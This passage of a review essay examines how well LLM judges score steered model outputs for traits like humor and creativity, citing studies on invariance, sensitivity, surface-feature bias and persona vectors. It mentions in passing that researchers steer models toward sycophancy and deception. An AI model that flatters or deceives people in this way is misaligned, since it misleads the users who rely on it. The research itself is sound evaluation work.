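The same reasoning makes some of Contreras's results look better for the judges. When the judges' averages include all 2,500 replies, they correlate with people's averages at 0.63 for guardedness, 0.59 for responsiveness, 0.55 for boldness and 0.53 for verbosity. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises these correlations to between 0.78 and 0.95. Deference reaches only 0.45. With 25 models the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that judges from early 2026 could rank models on several traits about as well as a much larger human panel would. The best models of late 2026 are stronger and may make better judges.

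Automated judges also make larger studies possible. The 151 people in that study rated 12% of the replies, at $2.50 a session. Adding prompts can improve reliability more than adding raters, as it did in the brick and knife ratings, and an automated judge can score extra prompts at little cost. A judge that agrees moderately with human raters and scores 500 prompts may well estimate an average better than three people scoring 20, if its errors aren't all in the same direction.

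### From unsteered to steered text

Steering can make the judge's errors all too high or all too low. If a vector added exclamation marks to all four of model B's jokes and changed nothing else, the judge's average would rise from 5 to 6 while people's average stayed at 5. As the earlier calculation showed, a judge can agree well with people on unsteered texts and still make these errors on steered ones.

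None of the comparisons between automated judges and people described above used texts from the same model before and after an intervention, which are the texts that steering studies compare. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, for example, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B for alternative uses of objects and steered it by adding to the prompt a description of a person whose perspective it should take. Qwen3.6 27B judged the answers' creativity, and the average score rose from 2.72 without a description to 3.10 with descriptions that an algorithm had evolved to be unlike one another.

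Similar rankings of 25 models by Qwen and people would only weakly support that rise of 0.38. Besides adding any originality, the descriptions change the topics and wording of Gemma's answers, and Qwen may score answers with an unusual occupation or setting higher than people would. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this possibility. The baseline's interval of ±0.09, for example, reflects how much scores vary over five repeated runs. If Qwen overrated every answer written from an unusual perspective, it would do so in all five runs, and the interval would be just as narrow.

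## What automated judges respond to when a text is altered

Researchers could test whether Qwen overrates answers from unusual perspectives by rewriting one of Gemma's answers from an ordinary perspective, without changing the idea, and having Qwen score both versions. If people find the two versions equally creative but Qwen scores them differently, its score depends on something other than creativity. Comparing unrelated answers would show this less clearly, because answers from different perspectives usually contain different ideas too.

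A full test also needs edits that change the trait. A good judge of humor would score a joke the same without its exclamation mark but lower without its punch line.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, express this idea as two numbers. Let $J(x)$ be a judge's verdict on a text $x$. Let $P$ be an edit that preserves the trait and $C$ an edit that changes it. Then

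$$S = \Pr[J(P(x)) = J(x)] \qquad\qquad R = \Pr[J(C(x)) \neq J(x)]$$

A judge's invariance, $S$, is the share of trait-preserving edits that leave its verdict unchanged. Its sensitivity, $R$, is the share of trait-changing edits that change its verdict. Suppose a judge labels 20 replies "funny" or "not funny". If removing the exclamation marks leaves 18 of the verdicts unchanged, $S$ is 0.9. If removing the jokes changes 8 of them, $R$ is 0.4.

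A judge that calls every reply funny has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. Its verdict never changes, so it would pass any test for bias toward length, emoji or exclamation marks. A judge whose verdict changes after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both judges are useless, yet both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report $S$ and $R$ separately. A judge that changes 30% of its verdicts at random has $S = 0.7$ and $R = 0.3$, so an $R$ of 0.3 is impressive only if the verdict changes much less often when the trait stays the same.

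Making a paragraph more formal changes its tone but doesn't necessarily change its scientific claim, so the same edit can test a judge's sensitivity when it scores tone and its invariance when it scores the claim. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much a score should change, since replacing "some patients" with "all patients" alters one word but makes a much broader claim.

The formula for $R$ counts changes in either direction, so a judge that called a reply funny only after its joke was removed would count as sensitive. For humor, it would be better to count only changes in the right direction.

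### Small edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested judges on overclaiming, or claiming more than the evidence supports. One model edited sentences about scientific findings, and a model from a different family checked the edits. Three people then read 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either one overclaimed. The researchers kept 246 edits that most of these readers judged to have changed the claim and 96 that most judged not to have.

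Seven judges from other model families scored the sentences. The researchers converted the scores into verdicts, choosing a threshold for each judge so that the trait-preserving edits left at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged. The table gives averages over the seven judges.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---:|
| Add or remove formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Use a more formal register | No | 5.3% |
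| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Add an unsupported word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |

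On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges missed about two in three of the changes that people had confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest $R$, at 0.093, but tied for the highest invariance, at 0.979. A team that tested only for surface biases would have ranked Llama 4 Scout above Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures may understate how sensitive a judge can be in a steering study. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and the best models of late 2026 may be considerably more sensitive. $R$ also leaves out score changes too small to cross the threshold and change the verdict, such as a slight drop after a hedge is removed. An average of raw scores would include them.

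The average invariance score, $S$ = 0.945, is probably too favorable because it excludes edits that make a sentence longer, and length is the surface feature that people worry about most. The researchers wrote two kinds of lengthening edits but left them out because their readers disagreed too often about whether the longer versions claimed more. One reader in three thought that adding a more precise description of something changed the claim.

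$S$ also doesn't account for the direction of the judge's errors. If they were all in the same direction, even a low error rate would matter, because steering can change many features at once. If ten independent edits each had a 5.5% chance of raising the verdict, at least one would raise it in $1 - 0.945^{10} = 43\%$ of replies.

Chen and colleagues did not test humor or creativity, so 0.319 does not measure how sensitive judges are to either. They chose overclaiming partly because a small edit can change it cleanly and people can check the result. Any two of their readers agreed on about 85% of pairs, far more than people usually agree about jokes. A judge might find a missing joke easier to detect than a missing "may", but a badly timed joke much harder. The general point still applies to humor, where evidence that emoji don't affect a judge's scores isn't evidence that jokes do.

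### Labels that surface features can predict

Researchers also defend judges by citing their agreement with the labels in public datasets, where each prompt has two responses and a label marks the better one. Chen and colleagues checked how many of these labels a program could reproduce without understanding the responses. Their simplest program used only the length of the responses. Others used counts of punctuation, digits and hedging words, or short sequences of characters.

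| Dataset | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---:|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

Guessing would reproduce 50%. A fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because its responses were rated one at a time. Surface features predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

RewardBench overcorrected for length bias. Its designers tried to keep the better response from being the longer one, so that judges wouldn't gain by favoring length. In the published dataset, the better response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter response would therefore be right 59.7% of the time, and a judge biased toward brevity would look better than it is. RM-Bench, which was hardest to predict, includes every response in three styles, so style is a weak clue to which answer is correct.

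The result for MT-Bench is harder to interpret, because its labels are people's votes. People may prefer long responses because they are long, or good responses may need more words. Sequences of characters also carry some meaning, so that program had some information about content. Still, if surface features reproduce 67% of the labels and a judge reproduces 75%, most of the judge's advantage over guessing could come from surface features. A team with human preferences between pairs of jokes could run the same check in an afternoon, using length, exclamation marks and emoji.

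### Nonsense in a literary style

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. To make the text steadily worse while adding signs of literary ambition, he inserted words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He then asked OpenAI's models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality.

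The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, and one included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. They consistently rated such nonsense above simpler versions, even when they reasoned before answering. He also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

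The Star gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The original passage was also easy to beat, since three flat sentences about the weather have little literary quality to lose. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubted that people are very different from the models, and the experiment as reported has no human ratings to test this. Readers might well give the plain version a 2 and the nonsense version a 4. But if they gave the nonsense a 1, anyone using such a judge to steer a model toward literary quality could end up with literary-sounding text that means little.

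Reusing the same sentences to test later models may also give unreliable results. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to label some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. Testing with new passages would avoid this problem.

Critics had already accused GPT-5 of writing fiction that sounded literary but made little sense. One explanation was that OpenAI had optimized the model for text that other language models rate highly. Neither the fiction nor Heilig's ratings can confirm this, because a model could also learn from ordinary books and reviews that rare words go with literary prestige. It might then overuse those words when writing and overrate them when judging, even if its training used no automated judge.

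Training on people's preferences is another possible cause. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers who shared the researchers' understanding of kitsch reliably found stories by language models kitschier than stories by people, yet almost everyone enjoyed the models' stories more. One group, who seemed to enjoy writing that was easy to take in, preferred the model's story 80% of the time when they found it kitschier and 52% when they didn't. Training a model to please readers like these could produce overripe prose without any automated judge. Preference training explains outright nonsense less well, unless people enjoy that too. Researchers could test the two explanations by training one copy of a model on human preferences and another on an automated judge's, then asking people to rate both copies' stories for coherence.

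### "More creative" and "better"

Scrambling a story's words is a cruder edit than Heilig's, and the scrambled version is clearly worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used scrambling to test two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a base model learns to imitate example answers. It then goes through preference training, where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

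Each judge compared 60 stories with copies of themselves whose words had been shuffled. The researchers had the judge complete the sentence "The more creative response is Response" and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then repeated the test with "better" in place of "creative".

| Judge | Chose the intact story as more creative | Chose the intact story as better |
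|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference training | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A" regardless of which story was A, so they scored close to chance. Zephyr's fine-tuned judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. By the formula for $R$, this judge is highly sensitive, but in the wrong direction. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text is good.

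The word substitution in the "better" question produced an ungrammatical phrase, "The more better response". When the researchers corrected the grammar and retested the two fine-tuned judges, both still passed. Changing the question's format also made little difference, so the word "creative" was almost certainly the cause.

These models have 7 billion parameters and come from 2023 and 2024, and a leading model of 2026 would very likely recognize scrambled text. But one word in a judge's instructions can determine whether the judge works. Heilig's result suggests that larger models may also reward strangeness when asked about an artistic quality, although his nonsense text followed English grammar. A creativity judge should therefore have to pass a test on scrambled or meaningless text, with the exact instructions the study will use.

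Passing that test isn't enough, however. Nik Khah and Bahreini also paired each story with an intact story written for a different prompt. Even when asked which was better, the judges chose the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. Creative work usually has to be appropriate as well as new, but a steering vector that made stories wander off the subject might barely lower the scores these judges give.

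The same study tested whether training, which made the models' own stories more predictable, also made them prefer predictable stories as judges, as the researchers suspected. They estimated that no trained judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by as much as one percentage point, but they couldn't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. A change in how a model writes therefore doesn't necessarily change what it prefers as a judge.

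### Weakening famous prose

Scrambling a text damages all the features of good prose at once. To find out which ones affect a judge's score, Moëll (2026) weakened them separately in *What is Good?*, using passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. For example, the house described as "spiteful" in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* became "mean". DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, two models that write out their reasoning before answering, rated each version from 1 to 10.

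| Edit | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replace sophisticated words with common ones | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Remove imagery and sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Make all sentences short and uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Rewrite in a neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simplify the sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The DeepSeek figures average five runs, while QwQ had one run and missed one of its voice ratings.

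In its written reasoning, DeepSeek often praised "precise vocabulary" in the best texts, but replacing that vocabulary lowered the score by less than half a point. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what its score depends on. Many judges explain their verdicts, and when scoring humor, one that praises a reply's wordplay may give the same score without it.

These results don't establish that the judges undervalue vocabulary. Moëll had no human ratings of the same edits, and people might also care more about sentence structure. The edits also differ in size, since rewriting a passage in a neutral voice changes far more than swapping a few words. Fame may have affected the scores too. Earlier in the study, DeepSeek named the author or the work for four of five literary passages, and it may have kept giving *Beloved* a high score because it recognized the passage. Reputation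 can't fully explain the scores, though, since applying every edit lowered them by more than half.

The averages hide large differences between authors. Putting the text in a neutral voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. An edit set for humor should include several kinds of joke, because explaining the joke ruins a pun but may do little harm to a funny anecdote.

Changing vocabulary had a small effect in Moëll's study, while extravagant words raised the score in Heilig's. The studies used different models and edited in opposite directions, which may explain the difference. Moëll removed rarer words from text such as a passage by Woolf, which still had plenty of other signs of quality. Heilig added extravagant words to a flat passage about a man in the rain, which had no signs of quality to begin with. Steering usually adds features to a model's ordinary replies,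 so edits that add markers to plain text are the closer test.

### Length, format and order

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to the trait, as they did to the authorship labels on Queneau's passages. Research from 2023 onward has repeatedly found that judges favor longer answers, answers with lists or bold type, and answers in a certain position.

Length and format may affect automated judges less than they did in 2023, at least for factual text. Formatting changed only 2.9% of the verdicts on scientific claims. Across Chen and colleagues' seven judges, the correlation between a sentence's length and its score was between 0.03 and 0.11. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Norman, Rivera and Hughes of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, which put the bias toward wordiness below 0.011 for every judge. However, these studies didn't give older and newer judges the same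 test, so they don't establish a decline.

For stories, the small judges' biases mostly grew with training. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how the probability of choosing a story changed with the logarithm of its length, holding its predictability fixed. If the logarithm is the natural one, a story twice as long as its rival gained or lost the following number of percentage points:

| Judge | Asked "more creative" | Asked "better" |
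|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2, base | +0.3 | −4.8 |
| OLMo-2, final | +7.5 | −11.0 |
| Zephyr, base | +8.4 | +4.9 |
| Zephyr, preference training | +14.0 | +12.1 |

The final OLMo-2 judge favored longer stories when asked about creativity and shorter ones when asked about quality, so no single correction for length would work for both questions. These correlations are between different stories, and some of the longest stopped mid-sentence at a word limit, so length may not explain the whole pattern. Padding or trimming the same story would test the effect of length more directly, provided people agreed that the padding left it equally good.

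Order also had a growing effect. When the OLMo-2 judges compared stories for creativity, swapping the order changed the probability of choosing a given story by an average of 15 percentage points for the base model and 37 for the final one. For Zephyr, the change rose from 15 to 21 points. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This prevents position from favoring either text, but the average is uninformative if the judge's answers depend only on position. A judge that always gives "A" a 90% probability, for example, gives each text 90% in one order and 10% in the other, for an average of 50%. A steering study with such a judge would find no effect even if steering had worked.

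### Keeping the joke or keeping the tone

For humor, the two most useful edits are to remove the joke while keeping a playful tone, and to keep the joke while flattening the tone. Applied to the kettle reply from earlier, they give four versions:

| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain tone** | Rinse it twice, or once if you used very little vinegar. | Rinse it twice, or once if you have guests you would like to leave. |
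| **Playful tone** | Buckle up, kettle fans!!! Rinse it twice, or once if you used very little vinegar!!! | Buckle up, kettle fans!!! Rinse it twice, or once if you have guests you would like to leave!!! |

Text of similar length has to replace the joke. Otherwise, a lower score could reflect either the missing joke or the shorter length.

Suppose that a judge and a panel of readers score many such sets from 0 to 100, with these averages:

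| Version | Judge | Readers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain, no joke | 20 | 10 |
| Plain, joke | 30 | 50 |
| Playful, no joke | 50 | 15 |
| Playful, joke | 60 | 55 |

The judge gives 10 points for a joke and 30 for a playful tone, while readers give 40 for the joke and 5 for the tone. In the equation $\Delta J = a\,\Delta T + b\,\Delta M$, a single rise in the score could come from the trait or the marker. Changing only the joke (the trait) or only the tone (the marker) shows how much each one adds.

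In the earlier example, a humor vector raised the judge's average score from 30 to 55. If a joke raises this judge's score by 10 points, adding one such joke to every reply couldn't account for the 25-point increase. Adding a playful tone to five out of six replies could, even without any jokes. The model might still be funnier, but this judge's score would be poor evidence of that.

A fifth version could keep the joke's form but spoil its meaning: "Rinse it twice, or once if you have guests you would like to seat." It has the same rhythm and unexpected guests, but the reader can't infer why a badly rinsed kettle would help. A judge that scores it as highly as the working joke is probably responding to surprise alone, much as Zephyr's fine-tuned judge did with scrambled stories.

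People have to rate the versions before a judge does, because the labels "joke" and "tone" describe only what the editor intended to change. Flattening the tone may also make a joke less funny, since delivery is part of comedy, though some deadpan jokes improve without exclamation marks. Researchers can then use the readers' scores as the standard and check whether the judge's scores change in the same direction and by a similar proportion. Three readers, as in Chen and colleagues' study, may be enough to confirm that a joke is missing, but subtler edits would need a much larger panel because individual ratings of humor are so unreliable.

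The set should include replies from both the steered and unsteered models, because a judge that doesn't change its score for one exclamation mark may change it for twelve. The model that writes the edits should come from a different family than the judge, because some judges give their own writing higher scores. The original texts also need to score below the maximum, so that an edit can raise their scores. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge that wasn't told who had written the stories gave every model-written one a perfect score for originality and for creativity.

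For short fiction, the corresponding edits would replace a surprising plot turn with a predictable one in the same style, or remove dense metaphor and leave the plot alone. Such edits are hard to automate. Nik Khah and Bahreini made Zephyr's word choice more random to try to get stories that were less predictable but equally good. In the four pairs they rated blind, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the more random ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of the more random stories described a river on a map and then said that the river hadn't existed for centuries. A judge that scored the ordinary stories higher might be penalizing originality, or it might only be penalizing inconsistencies like this one.

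## Steering experiments scored by an automated judge

Editing texts tests a judge in isolation. In many steering experiments, including Subbiah and colleagues' study of writing styles, researchers also use the judge to help build the vector whose effects it later scores.

### The persona vectors pipeline

A widely copied method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and the method builds one automatically from a short description. The team worked mainly on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination, but also tried humor, politeness, apathy and optimism. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, reused it. With minor variations, the steps are these:

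1. A researcher writes a description of the trait.
2. The description becomes five pairs of opposing instructions, such as "be humorous" and "be serious", along with 20 questions for building the vector and 20 for testing it.
3. The model answers each building question under each instruction. This produces 100 replies that should show the trait and 100 that shouldn't.
4. A judge scores these replies, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't follow their instruction.
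5. The researchers compute the vector from the remaining replies in the usual way and add it while the model answers the test questions.
6. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence.

The test questions are new, so the vector can't succeed just by fitting the questions used to build it, but the description and often the judge stay the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both filtering and scoring, and defined humorous as favoring "jokes, wordplay, comedic observations, or a playful tone" over a straightforward style. By that definition, the kettle reply that opens with "Buckle up, kettle fans!!!" is humorous even without a joke. The instructions follow the definition and the judge's prompt includes it, so a vector that adds only a playful tone would get a high score.

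Filtering can make this worse. Take the judge from the earlier example, which gave 20 points to a plain reply, 30 to a plain joke, 50 to a playful reply without a joke and 60 to a playful joke. Suppose that the humorous instructions produce the following 100 replies, and that the filter keeps those scoring 50 or more:

| Reply | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain, no joke | 10 | 0 |
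| Plain, joke | 20 | 0 |
| Playful, no joke | 60 | 60 |
| Playful, joke | 10 | 10 |

Before filtering, 30% of the replies contain a joke and 70% are playful. After filtering, all the remaining replies are playful and 14% contain a joke. If the serious replies are neither funny nor playful, filtering cuts the vector's coefficient on jokes from 0.30 to 0.14 and raises its coefficient on playful tone from 0.70 to 1.00.

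### How people checked the judges

According to Zeng and colleagues, the original persona vectors team validated GPT-4.1-mini's scores against human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did their own check, using pairs of replies that the judge had scored below 20 and above 70. Two people each agreed with the judge's ranking on 91% of the pairs. Humor had the lowest agreement of the four traits, at 26 of 30 pairs for one person and 79 of 92 for the other.

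People therefore disagreed with the judge on about one humor pair in seven, even though its scores were more than 50 points apart. They would probably disagree more often about closer pairs. If the typical pair was 60 points apart, and people perceive a difference proportional to the judge's, plus normally distributed noise, then 86% agreement on those pairs implies about 67% at 25 points and 57% at 10. Averaging over many replies would reduce this noise, but not any bias toward steered replies.

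Choosing between two replies is also easier than scoring one. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with human annotations averaged 0.92 when it judged which of two responses showed more of a trait, but 0.79 when it judged whether the trait applied at all. Some of the figures behind the 0.92 average are based on very few comparisons.

Other checks used ratings of single replies. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), two people rated 120 replies steered at varying strengths. For a "Chinese" persona, their ratings correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's at 0.96 and 0.99. For a "frustrated" persona, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.70, although the two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.86. Frustration has fewer telltale words than the Chinese persona, so this difference resembles the one between steering toward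 French and steering toward humor. The paper also reports that every pair of scores agreed to within 1 point, but the judge's scale ran only from 0 to 1, so this is little evidence of agreement.

*PERSONA* (2026) reports the closest agreement. Three experts rated 200 replies from 1 to 5, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of each judge, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers selected replies to cover the whole range of each trait, which raises correlations. The average ratings were also almost identical, at 3.28 for both judges and 3.29 for the experts. That is encouraging, but a judge could match the overall average while scoring steered replies too high and unsteered ones too low, so separate averages for the two groups would be more useful.

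Some studies rely on another team's validation. Zeng and colleagues used an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge their 53 traits, which included humor. Its scores for evil, hallucination and sycophancy changed in similar ways to GPT-4.1-mini's as steering grew stronger. They describe this as support for exploratory work, which seems fair. But it only weakly supports the humor scores, because humor was not among the three traits they compared, and gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models under study.

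### A creativity vector that may encode events

An early creativity experiment used the steering vector itself as the outcome measure. In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024) took 500 story prompts and had GPT-4o write an uncreative version of each. To get the vector, they subtracted Llama 3 8B's average activations on the uncreative prompts from its average activations on the originals. (This is a different Olson from the one behind the Divergent Association Task.)

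The vector may encode eventfulness more than creativity, because GPT-4o made the uncreative prompts mostly by removing events from the originals. In one pair, a space tanker that crashes and spills its cargo instead "delivers its cargo without incident". In another, an interrogation becomes one in which nobody reveals anything interesting. The paper's sample story fits this reading. Its prompt describes survivors who follow a Magic Eight Ball, "but nothing particularly significant happens". The unsteered model discusses the ball and asks the user a question, while the steered model has a grizzled survivor named Arin ask whether the group will find salvation.

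An eventful plot can still be completely stale, and a poem can be original without any events. Events do have some bearing on creativity, and a story is often better when something happens in it. The paper itself cautions that its notion of creativity is closely tied to creative writing.

The researchers scored creativity in three ways. When Llama models rated the stories from 0 to 9, most stories got about 7, with or without steering. The second score was the cosine between the model's activations and the creativity vector, averaged over the text. This score rose sharply with steering, but it may have had no choice. For an activation $h$ and a vector $a$ of length 1, the cosine after steering is

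$$\cos(h+\lambda a,\,a) = \frac{h\cdot a+\lambda}{\lVert h+\lambda a\rVert}$$

where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Unless $h$ already lies along $a$, this increases with $\lambda$ for any vector. If $h$ has length 10 and is at right angles to $a$, a strength of 3 raises the cosine from 0 to 0.29. A random vector would do the same. When researchers measure activations at the layer they steered, after adding the vector, the rise confirms only that they added it.

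Only the third test involved a person. One human annotator and the larger Llama 3 70B compared pairs of steered and unsteered stories and did about equally well at identifying the more creative one, with agreement above 70%. This suggests that steering changed something a reader could notice. Results from one annotator can't establish whether other readers would call that change creativity. Also, the uncreative prompts had specified uneventful stories, so a preference for eventful stories could explain the choices.

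### Trait scores across 50 behaviors

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested how scores change with steering strength for 50 behaviors, from double spacing to narcissism. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers with a separate rubric for each trait. The paper appears to be another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, whose low coherence scores came up earlier.

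Trait scores typically rose at low steering strengths, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance scores fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths. The fall in trait scores probably reflects incoherent text, since a reply has to be readable to show much agreeableness. The judge's trait scores therefore peak before the text becomes unreadable, and readers might see the most of the trait at a different strength.

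The comparison with prompting depended on the behavior:

| Behavior | Steering vector | Prompt, same model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that vectors can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Alternatively, a general rubric for extraversion may be easier to satisfy than one for Marie Curie, because a lively tone may be enough. Across all 50 behaviors, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. Many steered replies evidently expressed the trait but neglected the question.

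Scores at the highest steering strengths need extra care because Bas and Novak treated a score as missing when the judge refused to answer or gave little probability to any number. If that happened more often with garbled replies, the averages at high strengths describe only the replies that the judge could score.

### Why two judges can share an error

Many researchers add a second judge to show that their results don't depend on the first. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) ran 2,304 steering experiments and had both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the results. They calculated the two judges' agreement over 72 conditions, which combined nine concepts, two models, two kinds of vector and two ways of applying them.

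| Statistic | Value |
|---|---:|
| Correlation | 0.84 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, raw scores | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, after putting both judges on one scale | 0.85 |

The two judges ranked the conditions similarly, but Gemini's scores averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.22. A team with a fixed cutoff for successful steering could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge it used. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.78 and describes it as measuring absolute agreement. However, the reported test statistic of 8.02 gives 0.78 under the formula for consistency, $(8.02-1)/(8.02+1)$, which ignores differences in the judges' average scores.

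Because human annotation at this scale was impractical, Jafari and colleagues treated the judges' scores as the truth and trained a program to predict them from the steered model's internal signals. The program would also learn to predict any error in those scores.

As with the human raters who shared a liking for long replies, a high correlation between judges can't rule out such an error. Suppose that each judge's score is the trait, plus an error that both judges share, plus an error of its own. If these parts are independent, the judges correlate at

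$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance due to the trait, $\sigma_S^2$ the variance of the shared error and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of each judge's own error. The correlation depends only on the sum of the first two. When $r = 0.84$, each judge's correlation with the trait could have any of these values:

| Share of the common variance due to the trait | Judge's correlation with the trait |
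|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 0% | 0 |

Judge models from different companies can share an error because they were trained on much of the same text or on people's preferences. In this study, the judges also received the same prompt. If that prompt counts a playful tone as humor, every judge that follows it will reward a playful tone, and the judges will agree more the more closely they follow it. A second judge with an independently written definition of humor would be a better test, and a panel of readers would be better still.

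The concepts in this study, which included London, weddings and anger, were also easy to recognize. The models continued the words "I think". Judges who agree on whether a text mentions London may still disagree on whether a toast is funny.

### Present or done well

The broadest comparison of steering methods so far also measures whether a concept is present. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, and applied it to 23 methods, including prompting, further training and steering vectors, on two Gemma 2 models. As a control, the researchers built a vector from examples randomly reassigned to its two sides.

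GPT-4o-mini gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or clear expression of the concept. It scored relevance to the question and fluency on the same scale. An overall score, taken from an earlier benchmark called AxBench, combines the three:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Here $C$ is concept expression, $I$ is relevance and $F$ is fluency, and $O$ is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent reply that clearly expresses the concept but is only loosely relevant gets $3/(0.5+1+0.5) = 1.5$. This harmonic mean prevents a high concept score from making up for ignoring the question.

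SteerScope adds side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. The table gives results for some of the methods on the smaller model, measured on the scale from 0 to 2 against the unsteered model:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt written by a model for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
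| Difference of averages, as in persona vectors | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a trained vector that adjusts its strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the best prompt but reduced relevance more. The same pattern held when Yang and colleagues averaged 11 side effects. On both models, no method that steers activations beat that prompt on concept expression without greater side effects. Some methods that win on AxBench lose this advantage under the wider comparison. However, the average weights all 11 side effects equally, and worse performance in mathematics might not matter to someone who uses the model only to write speeches.

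Users who steer a model toward a concept such as London mostly want the concept to be present, but users who steer it toward humor also want the humor to be good. A reply with a clear but terrible pun would get the top score of 2, the same as a reply that made a whole room laugh. A scale from 0 to 100 has the same problem if it measures only how strongly the trait appears, as in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study, where the judge gave 0 for "trait absent" and 100 for "trait strongly present". Humor would be strongly present in an answer with eight puns, even though most people would prefer an answer with one good pun.

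### Originality and elaboration in BILLY

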